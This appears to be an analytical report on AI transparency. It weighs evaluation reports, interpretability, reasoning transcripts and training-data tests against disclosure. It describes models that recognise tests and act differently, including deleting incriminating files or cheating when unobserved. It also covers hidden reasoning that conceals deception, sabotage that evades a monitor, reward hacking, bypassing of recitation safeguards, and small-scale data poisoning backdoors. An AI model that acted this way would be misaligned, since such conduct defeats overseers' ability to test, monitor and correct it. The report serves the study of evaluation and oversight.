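Even a fully independent auditor may ask the public to accept a conclusion without the evidence. Cotra objects that a field cannot develop safety standards this way, because other researchers need to see the evidence to find mistakes in the reasoning. Her concern applies to METR's assessment of Anthropic, which reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Without seeing that evidence, readers can't judge whether METR weighed it well, and other experts can't offer a better interpretation.

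Redaction is not always so damaging. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, on the pilot with four companies, states that, except where it notes otherwise, the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions. The subject may explain the difference, since competitors would like to have details of how AI speeds up research.

When evidence must stay secret, a second qualified team could examine it separately. If both teams reached the same conclusion, the public would have less reason to worry about one auditor's judgement or loyalties. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that companies could, in some cases, give the unredacted report to a regulator. OpenAI's board committee is a weaker substitute because it is part of the organisation being examined.

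## Whether evaluation reports can replace knowledge of model internals

Leading developers already offer evaluation reports in place of information about model internals. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!*, Anthropic published a long system card when it released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, but kept the models' size, architecture and training methods secret. An evaluation report may satisfy people who mainly want to know how a model will behave, but only if it has enough detail for them to judge the tests and the model behaves the same way in use as it did in testing.

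### What a good evaluation report contains

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed guidance in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, which lists 28 criteria for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They expect much of the standard to suit other subjects too, such as cybersecurity.

A report should identify the exact version of the model the developer tested. Companies often test an early version and release a later one, or test only a version with its safeguards switched on. Testing only with safeguards on can make a model look less dangerous than it will be once somebody bypasses them. STREAM therefore requires developers to state which safeguards were active and how hard the testers tried to get past them.

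Readers also need to know how much effort evaluators put into elicitation, which means getting the model to do its best. The same model can score very differently depending on the wording of the prompts, the tools it has, such as web search, and how many attempts it gets. A low score is not very reassuring if evaluators made little effort to raise it. In a sample answer that McCaslin and colleagues wrote for developers to copy, six full-time researchers spend eight weeks on elicitation and list their prompting methods, time limits and databases.

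A single score can be due to chance, so the report should give the number of questions and runs and a measure of uncertainty. It should also explain what a score would mean. Another sample answer describes a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting on which science undergraduates score 60%. A model that scores below 60% almost certainly lacks expert skill, because the test is easier than real laboratory work. A higher score is only weak evidence of danger, so further tests are needed. McCaslin and colleagues want developers to set such thresholds before seeing the results.

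An unreported test is the hardest omission to spot. A company could run ten tests and publish a faultless report on only the three that went well. Preregistration helps because the developer tells the public or a third party in advance which tests it will run and what would count as a bad result. STREAM gives credit for saying whether a threshold was preregistered, but a reviewer applying it looks at a single document and would not discover a test that the document omits.

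McCaslin and colleagues stress that STREAM grades reporting, not safety. A developer could get full marks for a clear account of a badly designed test. None of the 28 criteria requires an analysis of the model's internals.

Actual reporting is much less complete than this. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), a separate project from EvalCards, gathered about 100,000 published results covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks (standard tests). In 96.5% of cases, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing, most often the limit on answer length. For 180 combinations of model and benchmark, the database had results from both the developer and an outsider. The developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, and the outsiders' contained 16.6% of them. No benchmark record linked to a preregistration. The database draws partly on public leaderboards,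 so a setting that a developer gave only in a long PDF could count as missing.

Organisations also rarely check each other's scores. Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of the combinations had a result from only one party. When more than one organisation measured the same thing, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases.

### What a clean result proves

If a complete and honest report shows that a model passed every trial, the strength of that result depends on the number of trials. If the model fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in 1,000 trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>1000</sup>, which is 5% when *p* is about 0.3%. At any higher failure rate, 1,000 trials would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time, so an evaluator who sees none can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.3%.

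A model that fails once in 1,000 uses has a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 trials without a failure. As a rule of thumb, *n* trials without a failure put the upper limit on the failure rate at about 3/*n*. A thousand clean trials therefore can't rule out a rate just under 0.3%, which would mean almost 3,000 failures in a million uses. Showing that a model fails less than once in a million uses would take roughly three million clean trials.

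The trials in real test suites are not independent. The main behavioural audit of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026, consisted of 2,300 sessions based on about 1,150 scenarios, according to *Section 4a*, a summary of the system card. If some behaviour had never appeared in an audit of that size, the rule would put its rate below 0.13%. But if two sessions on the same scenario always turned out alike, there would be only 1,150 independent trials and the limit would double. Larger numbers of trials can mislead even more. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, published in September 2025, describes a test with about 52,000 prompts that tempted the model to deceive or sabotage people for its own ends. The model never did so on the half of the prompts where its step-by-step reasoning was switched on. The rule gives an upper limit of around 115 failures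 per million, but the prompts were variations on a fairly small set of invented situations, so that limit is weak evidence of how the model would behave in other situations.

The calculation also holds only if the trials are a fair sample of real use. This is close to true when the lender tests its credit assistant on last year's mortgage applications, though next year's applicants may differ. It is false for deliberate misuse, because attackers search for inputs that work. If a request for dangerous help succeeds 0.3% of the time, an attacker who sends 1,000 variations of it has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

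A further problem is that tests of dangerous abilities are reassuring only when the model fails, and strong models keep succeeding. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. METR judged that the model probably could not automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based this judgment partly on earlier trends, a little extra evidence from Anthropic, and mistakes it saw the model make.

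### Models that recognise tests

Running more trials doesn't help if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked on being in an evaluation in 16.6% of the institute's scenarios, compared with 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 1.6% for Claude Opus 4.1. It was no better than earlier models at identifying tests when asked directly. Apollo Research found unmistakable references to testing in 58% of its cases, compared with 22% for Opus 4.1. Sonnet 4.5 never engaged in deception in Apollo's tests, while other models did on up to 12% of attempts at some tasks, but Apollo could not rule out that test recognition explained part of the improvement.

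Anthropic's researchers examined one of its models with a sparse autoencoder, a second program that separates a model's internal activity into many features, some of which match a recognisable concept. People label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it. The researchers found that several features related to fake or fictional content had become more active on the company's test scenarios during training.

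The researchers then tried to suppress test recognition. In one version, they used much the same method as Tripathy and Buckmann. They compared the model's activity on two sentences, one describing an AI being tested and the other an AI talking with a user. While the model worked through the scenarios, they used this difference to push its activity away from the first and toward the second. The table shows the results for three sets of scenarios. "Misaligned" actions are ones like deleting evidence to avoid being replaced.

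| Scenarios | How often Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a test | Misaligned actions, normal | Misaligned actions, test recognition suppressed | Claude Sonnet 4, normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented temptations (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0 | Up to 8–9%, depending on the direction suppressed | About 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0 | Up to a few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0 | 0 | Not given for this experiment |

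In one scenario, the model worked for a company and could delete incriminating files during a maintenance window. Normally it refused emphatically and did not mention a test. When researchers suppressed one direction in its activations, it did its routine work and then deleted the files. The model may therefore have refused partly because it recognized the test without saying so, and a reader of the transcript could not have noticed this.

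By the earlier rule, 100 trials without a failure imply a failure rate below about 3%. The suppressed model exceeded that limit, so the clean result was a poor guide to how the model would act if it treated the situation as real. Discarding every trial in which the model mentions testing would leave fewer than 20 trials in the first set, and even 20 trials without a failure allow a failure rate of up to 14%. It would also miss trials in which the model recognized the test but did not state this.

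The experiment doesn't show that Sonnet 4.5 was secretly malicious. Pushing on a model's internal activity can damage its reasoning, and the researchers chose how hard to push by trial and error. Pushing equally hard in ten random directions produced no misaligned actions, which suggests that damage isn't the whole explanation. Anthropic could not rule out that some of its chosen directions also encoded something about good behaviour itself. Even with test recognition suppressed, the model behaved no worse than Sonnet 4. Anthropic concluded that test recognition explained only part of the improvement in the model's behaviour, and suspected that recognising a test may simply remind the model of ethical principles.

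The trend has continued in 2026. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Claude Mythos Preview's system card, says Anthropic's analysis of the model's internals indicated that in about 29% of transcripts from the main audit, the model considered that it might be in a test without saying so. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal activity largely distinguished tests from real use, though with only modest effects on behaviour so far. Other companies' models also recognise tests. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Meta's Muse Spark stated that it was being tested more often than any model Apollo had previously evaluated, and named Apollo and METR in its reasoning.

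For Anthropic's newest figures, an investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the tools linked test recognition to a concrete choice the model made. In the card for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These figures are higher than the 29% for Mythos Preview but not comparable with it, because the earlier figure covered any sign that the model was considering the possibility that it was being tested. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic says almost nothing about whether recognition made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, a reader can't tell how much to discount the good results.

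*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small outside experiment on how being told about a test changes a model's behaviour. In an environment with a tempting shortcut, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the older Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The experiment took a couple of days and used one environment, and its author calls it very tentative. But it required only prompts, so any outsider with black-box access could repeat it on a wider range of tasks, and developers could include the same measurement in their evaluation reports.

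Models can also make the opposite mistake and treat a real situation as a test. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error left the models connected to the internet. The models discounted signs that their surroundings were real. In its September system card, Anthropic raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after such incidents.

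Test recognition matters more for some questions than for others. A matched-pair test gives the credit assistant few clues that it is being tested, because the lender's old applications look just like its new ones. A rare, high-stakes situation, such as an opportunity to disable a company's monitoring, is much harder to imitate convincingly. A good test record is therefore weakest as evidence about such situations, where information from inside the model is most valuable.

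### What auditors find with different kinds of access

In 2024 most outside auditors could only send queries to a model, and Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that this was not enough. With queries alone, an auditor learns only how the model responds to the inputs that somebody thought to try. An auditor who has the weights can use the model's own computations to search for inputs that make it fail, train it further to bring out hidden abilities, and examine its internals. Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to have "outside-the-box" information, such as training methods, data and the developer's own test results. They thought that secure facilities and legal agreements could protect the developer's secrets.

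Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested this in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They first trained a model to have a secret aim. Developers often use a scoring program, called a reward model, to grade a language model's answers during training. The researchers wrote documents describing 52 invented quirks of reward models, such as giving higher marks to recipes that include chocolate, and trained the language model on them. They then rewarded it for exploiting most of the quirks. It began exploiting the others too, which suggested that it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models, whatever the user wanted. Finally, they trained it not to admit to this aim.

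Four teams then investigated the model, knowing only that something might be wrong with it. Three had the weights and the training data, and all three found the hidden aim. They searched the training data, tried to provoke behavior that would expose the aim, and examined the model's internal activity with sparse autoencoders. The fourth team had only black-box access and did not find the aim.

This is good evidence that access matters, but it does not isolate the value of model internals. The successful teams had both the internals and the training data, which the fourth team lacked, and the training data contained documents that practically described the problem. The comparison also included only one black-box team and one model. In a follow-up by researchers who already knew the answer, sparse autoencoders did point to the hidden aim without help from the training data. So did a purely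 behavioural test in which the model wrote the user's side of a conversation, where it had not learned to conceal the aim. Ordinary chat services don't usually allow this, so an auditor may need more access than a customer has even to run some behavioural tests.

A larger experiment in 2026 gave less clear support for white-box methods. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues built *AuditBench*, a collection of 56 models with 14 kinds of planted behaviour, such as secret political loyalties, that the models did not disclose when asked. They gave an AI investigator different sets of tools and compared how often it identified the behaviour. White-box tools sometimes helped, but the investigator did best with black-box tools that generated a wide variety of prompts. Some tools that gave useful clues on their own did not help the investigator reach the right answer. The behaviour was also much easier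 to identify in models trained on documents, as in the earlier experiment, than in models trained on examples of the behaviour.

The 2024 claim therefore needs some qualification. An auditor with the weights can run every black-box test and others too, so white-box access can't make an audit worse except by using up time. But it doesn't guarantee a better result, and an audit without it may still be useful if the developer permits varied and unusual prompting. All of these models had planted flaws, and nobody knows whether flaws that arise by accident are easier or harder to find.

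Outside testers in 2026 often get black-box access and answers to their questions. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) could query the model for ten business days and see its written reasoning. It also received scores on 212 benchmarks, a completed questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic employee. METR based its assessment mainly on the company's information, supplemented by its own tests. Its November summary for Mythos 5.2 refers readers to a later assessment based on much more internal information. METR (2026) drafted the summary, and Anthropic could edit it. None of this necessarily involved reading the model's internal computations.

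### Whether knowledge of internals can replace tests

A description of a model's architecture could not replace an evaluation report. Fable 5 is a public version of Mythos 5 with extra safeguards, so one description might fit both, although they respond differently to a dangerous request. Neither could the parameter count and computing power replace the report, because they give only a rough idea of how capable a model is likely to be.

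Interpretability methods offer more because they read what the model has learned. The simplest is a probe, which looks for a pattern in the model's internal activity that separates two kinds of example, such as honest and deceptive answers. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues at Apollo Research tried this in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). When set to wrongly flag 1% of ordinary chat responses, the probe caught 95–99% of deceptive ones in their tests. They still did not think this was good enough for a robust defence. A 1% false alarm rate would also mean 10,000 mistaken flags in every million ordinary responses.

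Researchers can also use a model's internals to learn something about its state during an action. Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive steps to finish a user's task. Anthropic's analysis of its internals indicated that the model represented these actions as transgressions as it carried them out, according to *Claude Fable 5*, a copy of the system card's summary. This helps developers because a model that doesn't recognise a rule needs a different correction from one that recognises the rule and breaks it anyway. But Anthropic learned about the reckless actions themselves by observing the model's behaviour.

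In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argues that interpretability will not give the high confidence some people hope for. Present tools capture only part of a model's activity and introduce errors. A researcher who finds no sign of deception can't tell whether there is none or the tool missed it. A model might spread a concept over many features, or represent deception in a form nobody has thought to look for, and more capable models may be harder to read. Nanda doesn't think tests are reliable enough either, because a deceptive model could behave well in them. He recommends combining several imperfect methods, including interpretability.

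The Sonnet 4.5 investigation supports both halves of this argument. Anthropic looked at which features had changed during training and found none related to deception or secrecy, but described the analysis as "far from airtight". The same tools worked much better for the narrower purpose of checking whether one set of tests could be trusted. For that purpose, the researchers already had a suspicion and a group of scenarios, and they could change the internal activity and see whether the behaviour changed.

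That investigation also shows why internal analysis depends on testing. A model has no activity to read until someone gives it an input, so the researchers measured features while the model worked through test scenarios. Without a scenario about sabotaging research, they could not have seen the model's activity when it had the chance to do so. Internal analysis can get more information from each trial and can sometimes catch a problem that the output conceals, as Tripathy and Buckmann did with loan applications. It still covers only the situations that someone has tested, unless researchers find a way to read a model's general dispositions directly from its weights.

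By 2026, AI systems were also doing some of this reading. For the Mythos 5.2 figures, a judge model decided whether the internal evidence connected the model's recognition of a test to a choice it made. Using a judge model lets a developer examine far more transcripts, but readers then need to know how often the judge is right. Reports of internal analyses need to include methods, error rates and omissions, just as reports of behavioural tests do.

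### Whether a model's written reasoning shows its reasons

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. A black-box auditor can read this text without special tools if the developer allows it. However, Mei and colleagues warned that the reasons a model gives may not match its decision, so the text may not show how the model works internally.

Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic measured how often this happens in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option. If a model switched to the suggested answer when given the hint, it had evidently used the hint, so honest reasoning should have mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. In another experiment, they trained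 a model in environments where it could earn a high score by exploiting a flaw. It learned to exploit the flaw in over 99% of cases, but in most of the environments its reasoning mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

Using a hint takes little thought, so a model can easily leave it out of its written reasoning. Complicated misbehaviour may be harder to plan without writing anything down. In a test called SHADE-Arena, Anthropic told models to complete a long task and a harmful side task without arousing the suspicion of another model that was monitoring them. When the monitor could read Sonnet 4.5's reasoning, 1.5% of attempts succeeded. The reasoning always revealed the misbehaviour, and these successes seemed to be the monitor's mistakes. When the researchers hid the reasoning from the monitor, 43% of attempts succeeded. This is strong evidence that written reasoning can be useful for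 supervision. But the models had been told to misbehave, and had no obvious reason to keep the plan out of their reasoning.

Faithfulness has become harder to measure since then. Anthropic reported in the same system card that it had no good dedicated test of faithfulness, because its newer models rarely showed the subtle misbehaviour that earlier tests, like Chen and colleagues', relied on. It expected Sonnet 4.5's reasoning to be "reasonably faithful" because reviewers had found no clearly misleading cases in a large sample of transcripts. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because a reviewer who reads only the transcript would have trouble spotting plausible reasoning that hides the real basis for an answer.

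*Claude Mythos Preview hides its reasoning*, a commentary on the Mythos Preview system card, highlights an episode in which the model deceived while its written reasoning looked innocent. Analysis of its internal activity showed that it had reasoned about deception beforehand. One episode doesn't show how common this is, but it does mean that a developer can't offer innocent-looking reasoning transcripts as proof of what happened inside the model.

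An outsider can sometimes check a model's account of its work without access to its internals. When peralice's graders marked some of Fable 5.2's work as cheating, the model's explanations were so convincing that the graders at first seemed to be wrong. But the explanations did not match the code, which contained different numbers from the ones the model had described, and the difference changed what the solution did.

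## Whether tests or open weights can replace training-data documentation

A novelist who wants to know whether a developer trained on her book would not need the developer's records if she could find out from the model itself. Membership inference uses how well the model predicts a text to estimate whether that text was in the training data. Extraction gets the model to reproduce the text. If the training data is public, researchers can also trace a model's output by searching the data for matching passages.

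### Membership inference

Training adjusts a model to predict its training texts, so it usually predicts them slightly better than similar texts it has never seen. Researchers measure this with the loss, a number that is low when the model gave a high probability to the words that came next. The simplest test flags a passage as training data if its loss is below some threshold. However, a standard legal notice also has a low loss because it is predictable. Better tests correct for this, for example by subtracting the loss that a second model gives to the same passage.

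Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tried five tests for whether a text was in a model's training data. They used Pythia, a family of models whose training data is public, and measured success by AUC, the chance that a test ranks a random training text above a random unused one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. On models with up to 12 billion parameters, no test scored above 0.6 except on code from GitHub, where the best result was about 0.72.

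Developers train on an enormous amount of text and usually go through it only about once, so a single document leaves little trace in the model. Unused texts also often resemble training texts, which makes the two hard to tell apart. In Wikipedia passages that were not in Pythia's training data, an average of 32.5% of seven-word sequences appeared somewhere in that data.

Duan and colleagues also explained why some earlier tests had seemed to work. Researchers had compared training texts with texts written after the model's training ended, so a test could succeed by telling old writing from new. When Duan and colleagues changed a few words in a training text, the tests often classified it as unused, which would be a problem for an author whose book exists in several editions.

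All five tests required little computation. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, examined whether a test that used much more would do better. They trained many reference models on random halves of a large pool of texts, so that about half of these models had seen any given text. They then checked whether the tested model's loss on a text was more like the losses of the reference models that had seen it or of those that had not.

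This took more than 4,000 reference models, the largest with about a billion parameters. Under ordinary training conditions the AUC stayed below 0.7, and for the largest model it was 0.553. When the researchers trained a smaller model on the same data ten times, the AUC rose to about 0.8, which suggests that texts with many copies in the training data are easier to detect.

An outsider could not repeat this on a leading commercial model, because it would require training many models of similar size and knowing how the developer trained the original. Hayes and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper limit on what tests using less computing power could achieve in the same setting. That limit may be different for the models people use today, because the models in the study were tiny by current standards and larger models were easier to test when the amount of training data stayed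 the same.

Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) argue in *Scaling Up Membership Inference* that membership inference does work on language models, but only when it combines evidence from many documents. Suppose a test classifies single paragraphs correctly 55% of the time. If its mistakes were independent, a majority vote over 1,000 paragraphs would be right about 99.9% of the time. The true figure would be lower, because paragraphs by one writer share a style and a subject, so the mistakes are not independent. Still, a newspaper with a large archive has a better chance of an answer than a journalist with a few articles.

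### What a flagged document proves

Suppose an authors' association tests 10,000 books, and the developer trained on 100 of them. The test flags 10% of the books the developer used and 1% of the rest, which comes to 10 training books and 99 others. Only 10 of the 109 flagged books, about 9%, were in the training data.

A flag raises the probability that a particular book was in the training data from 1% to 9%. That may justify asking the developer a question, but it would be poor evidence for an accusation. The absence of a flag lowers the probability only from 1% to 0.9%, because 90 of the 9,891 books that the test did not flag were in the training data.

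The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on how many of the candidate books the developer used. If it used half of them, about 91% of the same test's flags would be correct. If it used only 1%, the test would have to flag no more than about one in 10,000 unused books to reach the same 91%. The association doesn't know the proportion because the developer has not disclosed it.

The same calculation applies to the expensive test. Of the 1,000 texts that Hayes and colleagues' method scored as most likely to be training texts, 713 were. Guessing would have found about 500, because half of the pool consisted of training texts by design. A score that high therefore multiplied the odds by 713/287, or about 2.5. If only 1% of the pool had been training texts, the odds would have risen from 1:99 to about 2.5:99, so only about 2.4% of the texts with such a score would have been training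 texts.

### Extracting memorised text

When a model reproduces a long passage from a book word for word, the evidence is much stronger, because it is very unlikely to do so by chance. Researchers usually take 100 tokens (words or fragments of words) from a book, give the model the first 50 and check whether it continues with the other 50, roughly 37 words.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, applied this to 200 books and 14 models. With access to the weights, they could calculate the probability of the exact continuation instead of generating text over and over. They counted a passage as extracted if that probability was at least 0.1%, then moved ten characters along and repeated the calculation through the whole book. All 200 books came from Books3, a collection that circulated through file-sharing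 and that several developers are known to have trained on.

Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *1984* almost completely. For most of the other books, researchers could extract less than 2% of the text, even from this model. One of them was *Sandman Slim* by Richard Kadrey, who had sued Meta over its use of books. The novel was in Llama's training data, but they could recover no more than 0.4% of it at the thresholds they reported for it.

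Commercial models have safeguards against reciting books, but these do not always work. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave four such models a short opening from a book and repeatedly asked them to continue. They counted only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words. In their best runs, they recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. They first had to bypass the safeguards of the Claude and GPT models. The settings differed between models, so the figures cannot be used to rank them. Most attempts on other books recovered 10% or less.

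Extraction therefore works best for famous books, which have many copies and quotations online. The novelist's book is more likely to resemble *Sandman Slim*. If the model can't reproduce it, that is very weak evidence that the book wasn't in the training data, because a model does not memorise most of what it trains on.

Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and see memorisation where there is none. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reported that fine-tuning commercial models on some books made them recall others, with matches covering up to 85–90% of a book. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, objects that the measure counted matches of only five words. For each excerpt, the researchers also gave the model a detailed plot summary, which could contain wording from the book, and collected 100 attempts. That produced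 about 100 times as much text as the book, enough for some five-word phrases to match by chance. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* removed phrases that also appeared in the prompt, but it did not run the same procedure on books the models had never seen.

Cooper objects to the paper's headline figure, but accepts that some of the longer matches, which run to hundreds of words, are genuine, and thinks it plausible that fine-tuning could reveal a great deal of memorised text. The objection matters in practice because people considering lawsuits had contacted Cooper about citing the paper as evidence.

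### Comparing a book with one the model has never seen

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, propose telling memorised text from merely predictable text by running the same extraction test on similar passages that the model cannot have seen. One experiment tested the open model OLMo 2 32B on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from entries dated after that data ended. With continuations of ten tokens, the model reproduced 7.54% of the training passages and about 1.84% of the new ones, so predictability could explain about 24% of the apparent extraction rate. With 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, so matches were much rarer but far stronger evidence of memorisation.

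The comparison can be turned into a formal test. Suppose the novelist has *N* passages that the model has never seen, and *k* of them score at least as high as a passage from her book. The *p*-value is then

(*k* + 1) / (*N* + 1).

If she has 999 comparison passages and none scores as high as hers, the *p*-value is 1/1,000. A passage chosen in the same way but not used in training would have at most that chance of scoring so high. She would need a stricter threshold if she tested many passages and picked out the highest-scoring one.

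For whole books, Cooper and colleagues compared an older book with one the same author published after the model's training data ended. The novelist could do this if she has written something recently, although she would have to remove anything it quotes from older works. If an author has died or stopped writing, a researcher would have to use other people's books instead, which makes the result harder to interpret.

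Even this method misses some books. *Killer Instinct* was in Llama's training data, but almost none of its passages scored higher than those in the comparison book. The method can therefore confirm that a developer used a book, but it can't rule that out.

### What open weights add

Publishing the weights makes these tests considerably stronger. Cooper and colleagues used the weights of Llama 3.1 70B to calculate how likely it was to produce passages from *The Da Vinci Code*, and found evidence that it had memorised 68.5% of the book. Many of those passages were so improbable that nobody could get the model to write them in practice. Someone who could only generate text, with up to 100,000 attempts per passage, would have recovered 12.3% of the book word for word. Outsiders testing a closed model are usually limited to this weaker method.

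A model's weights do not record where a text came from. Microsoft's Phi 4 was not trained on whole copyrighted books, yet Cooper and colleagues extracted a few passages of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power* from it. The passages were well-known quotations, including lines from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama, which the model had probably learned from other sources. Extraction can show that particular words were in the training data, but not which copy the developer used.

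Under the *Bartz* ruling, the novelist would need to know whether the developer bought or pirated that copy, but a model could recite the same sentences either way. The weights contain no licence agreement or record of consent, so outsiders need records from the developer or whoever supplied the data.

Outsiders also cannot easily use tests to check whether a developer's list of sources is complete. If a developer says it trained on a certain dataset, a researcher can compare how well the model predicts that dataset with how well it predicts similar text not used in training. But to find a source the developer left out, the researcher has to guess what it was and have a copy to test. Shen and colleagues call this kind of verification very difficult.

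Developers can also publish weights while saying less about their data than before. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) finds that the report for Meta's first Llama model named its data sources and gave the proportion from each, but later Llama reports had no equivalent breakdown. The 27 open-weight releases it examined met, on average, about 5 of 24 criteria for disclosure about pretraining, the main stage of training on large amounts of text. Kochetkov describes the EU's public summary as the only routine source for copyright holders who want to know whether a developer respected their wishes. Open weights give them a useful second source, but mainly for works that a model has memorised.

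### Searching public training data

If a developer publishes the training data as well as the weights, the novelist can search the data for sentences from her book instead of inferring whether the book was included.

Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, built a tool that does this for a model's answers. It covers the full training data of the OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI, which for the largest of them comes to about 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. The tool works in five steps:

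1. It finds the longest passages in the answer that appear word for word in the training data.
2. It keeps the passages that are long and contain unusual words.
3. It retrieves up to ten training documents for each passage.
4. It merges overlapping passages and repeated documents.
5. It ranks the documents by how closely they relate to the question and answer.

The search takes about 4.5 seconds for a typical answer because the researchers sorted the data in advance, like words in a dictionary, so the tool can find a phrase without reading everything. For most documents from the main training data, users can also see the original web address.

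A match does not prove that the model learned the phrase from that document. The same words may be in documents that the tool did not display, or the model may have composed the phrase itself. Exact matching also misses altered text. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code with renamed variables and functions. OLMoTrace did well on very short pieces, but it fell far behind another method on those longer than 15 tokens because each new name interrupted the match.

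Public training data is therefore much better than tests or weights for finding out whether a text was included, but it may not show whether the developer had permission to use it. The novelist can see from a web address where a copy of her book came from, and an address on a pirate site is strong evidence that the developer did not have permission. If the copy came from a purchased collection, she would still need to see the contract.

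### Why test scores depend on the training data

A developer that offers test scores in place of training-data documentation also has to rule out contamination (test questions in the training data), and its own assurance may not be enough. OpenAI initially reported strong results for GPT-4 on programming problems from the site Codeforces and said there was no contamination. An outside check found that the model solved all ten of the pre-2021 problems it was given and none of the more recent ones. Such a large difference suggests that the older problems were in its training data, although the newer ones might also have been harder.

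In *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2024) examined the main models of 30 developers that had published scores on public tests. Only nine developers gave outsiders enough information to judge how much of the test material was in the training data. Four published the training data, and five published their own overlap figures and methods.

In a newer count, Islam and Zaman applied a stricter criterion to 41 releases of open-weight and open-source models available by the end of August 2026, and none met it. Some developers had measured the overlap between their training data and a few tests, but the criterion required more. Llama 3.1, which passed the 2024 count, failed this one. Publishing training data was no longer enough to pass, although outsiders can still use it to measure the overlap. Because the criteria differ, the two counts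 do not show that reporting got worse. The newer one also leaves out closed models, whose scores are the hardest for outsiders to check.

Developers can avoid some of the problem by using private tests. But *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) distinguishes five ways a model can get an answer without the ability the test is supposed to measure, and keeping the questions private prevents only one of them.

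| How the model gets the answer | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| It trained on the question | A website reprints the test | Keeping the test private |
| It trained on the source of the question | A private medical test uses published case reports | Checking those sources against the training data |
| It trained on later news of the outcome | The test asks for a "forecast" of something already known | Asking about events still undecided when the training data ends |
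| It trained on many questions of the same pattern | A new word problem follows a familiar template | Changing names and numbers, and reporting both scores |
| It finds the answer during the test | The model searches the web for the solution | Isolating the test and reading the transcripts |

Good data documentation would help with most of these problems. The data's cutoff date is enough to check for known outcomes, but checking for source documents requires a detailed list or a search of the data. Documentation would not help if the model looked up the answer during the test, since that depends on the run. Angulo and colleagues want developers to report each problem alongside the score and to write "unknown" where they cannot rule it out. None of the 41 documents in their audit dealt with all five. The two people who coded the documents often disagreed about when a category applied, so the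 audit's more detailed results are uncertain.

A developer can make its scores easier to interpret without publishing its whole dataset. Zhang and colleagues would accept a figure for how much the training data overlaps with each public test, and the method used to calculate it. An outside auditor with access to the data could check that figure without revealing anything else. This would help people who rely on the scores, but not the novelist.

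### Whether data documentation could replace testing

A full account of the training data would be a poor substitute for testing, because even experts cannot reliably predict a model's behaviour from a description of its data.

A very small part of the training data can have a large effect on a model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues added malicious documents to the training data of models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. About 250 documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a certain phrase. This number hardly changed with model size, although the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest. The malicious documents made up about 0.00016% of the largest model's training data.

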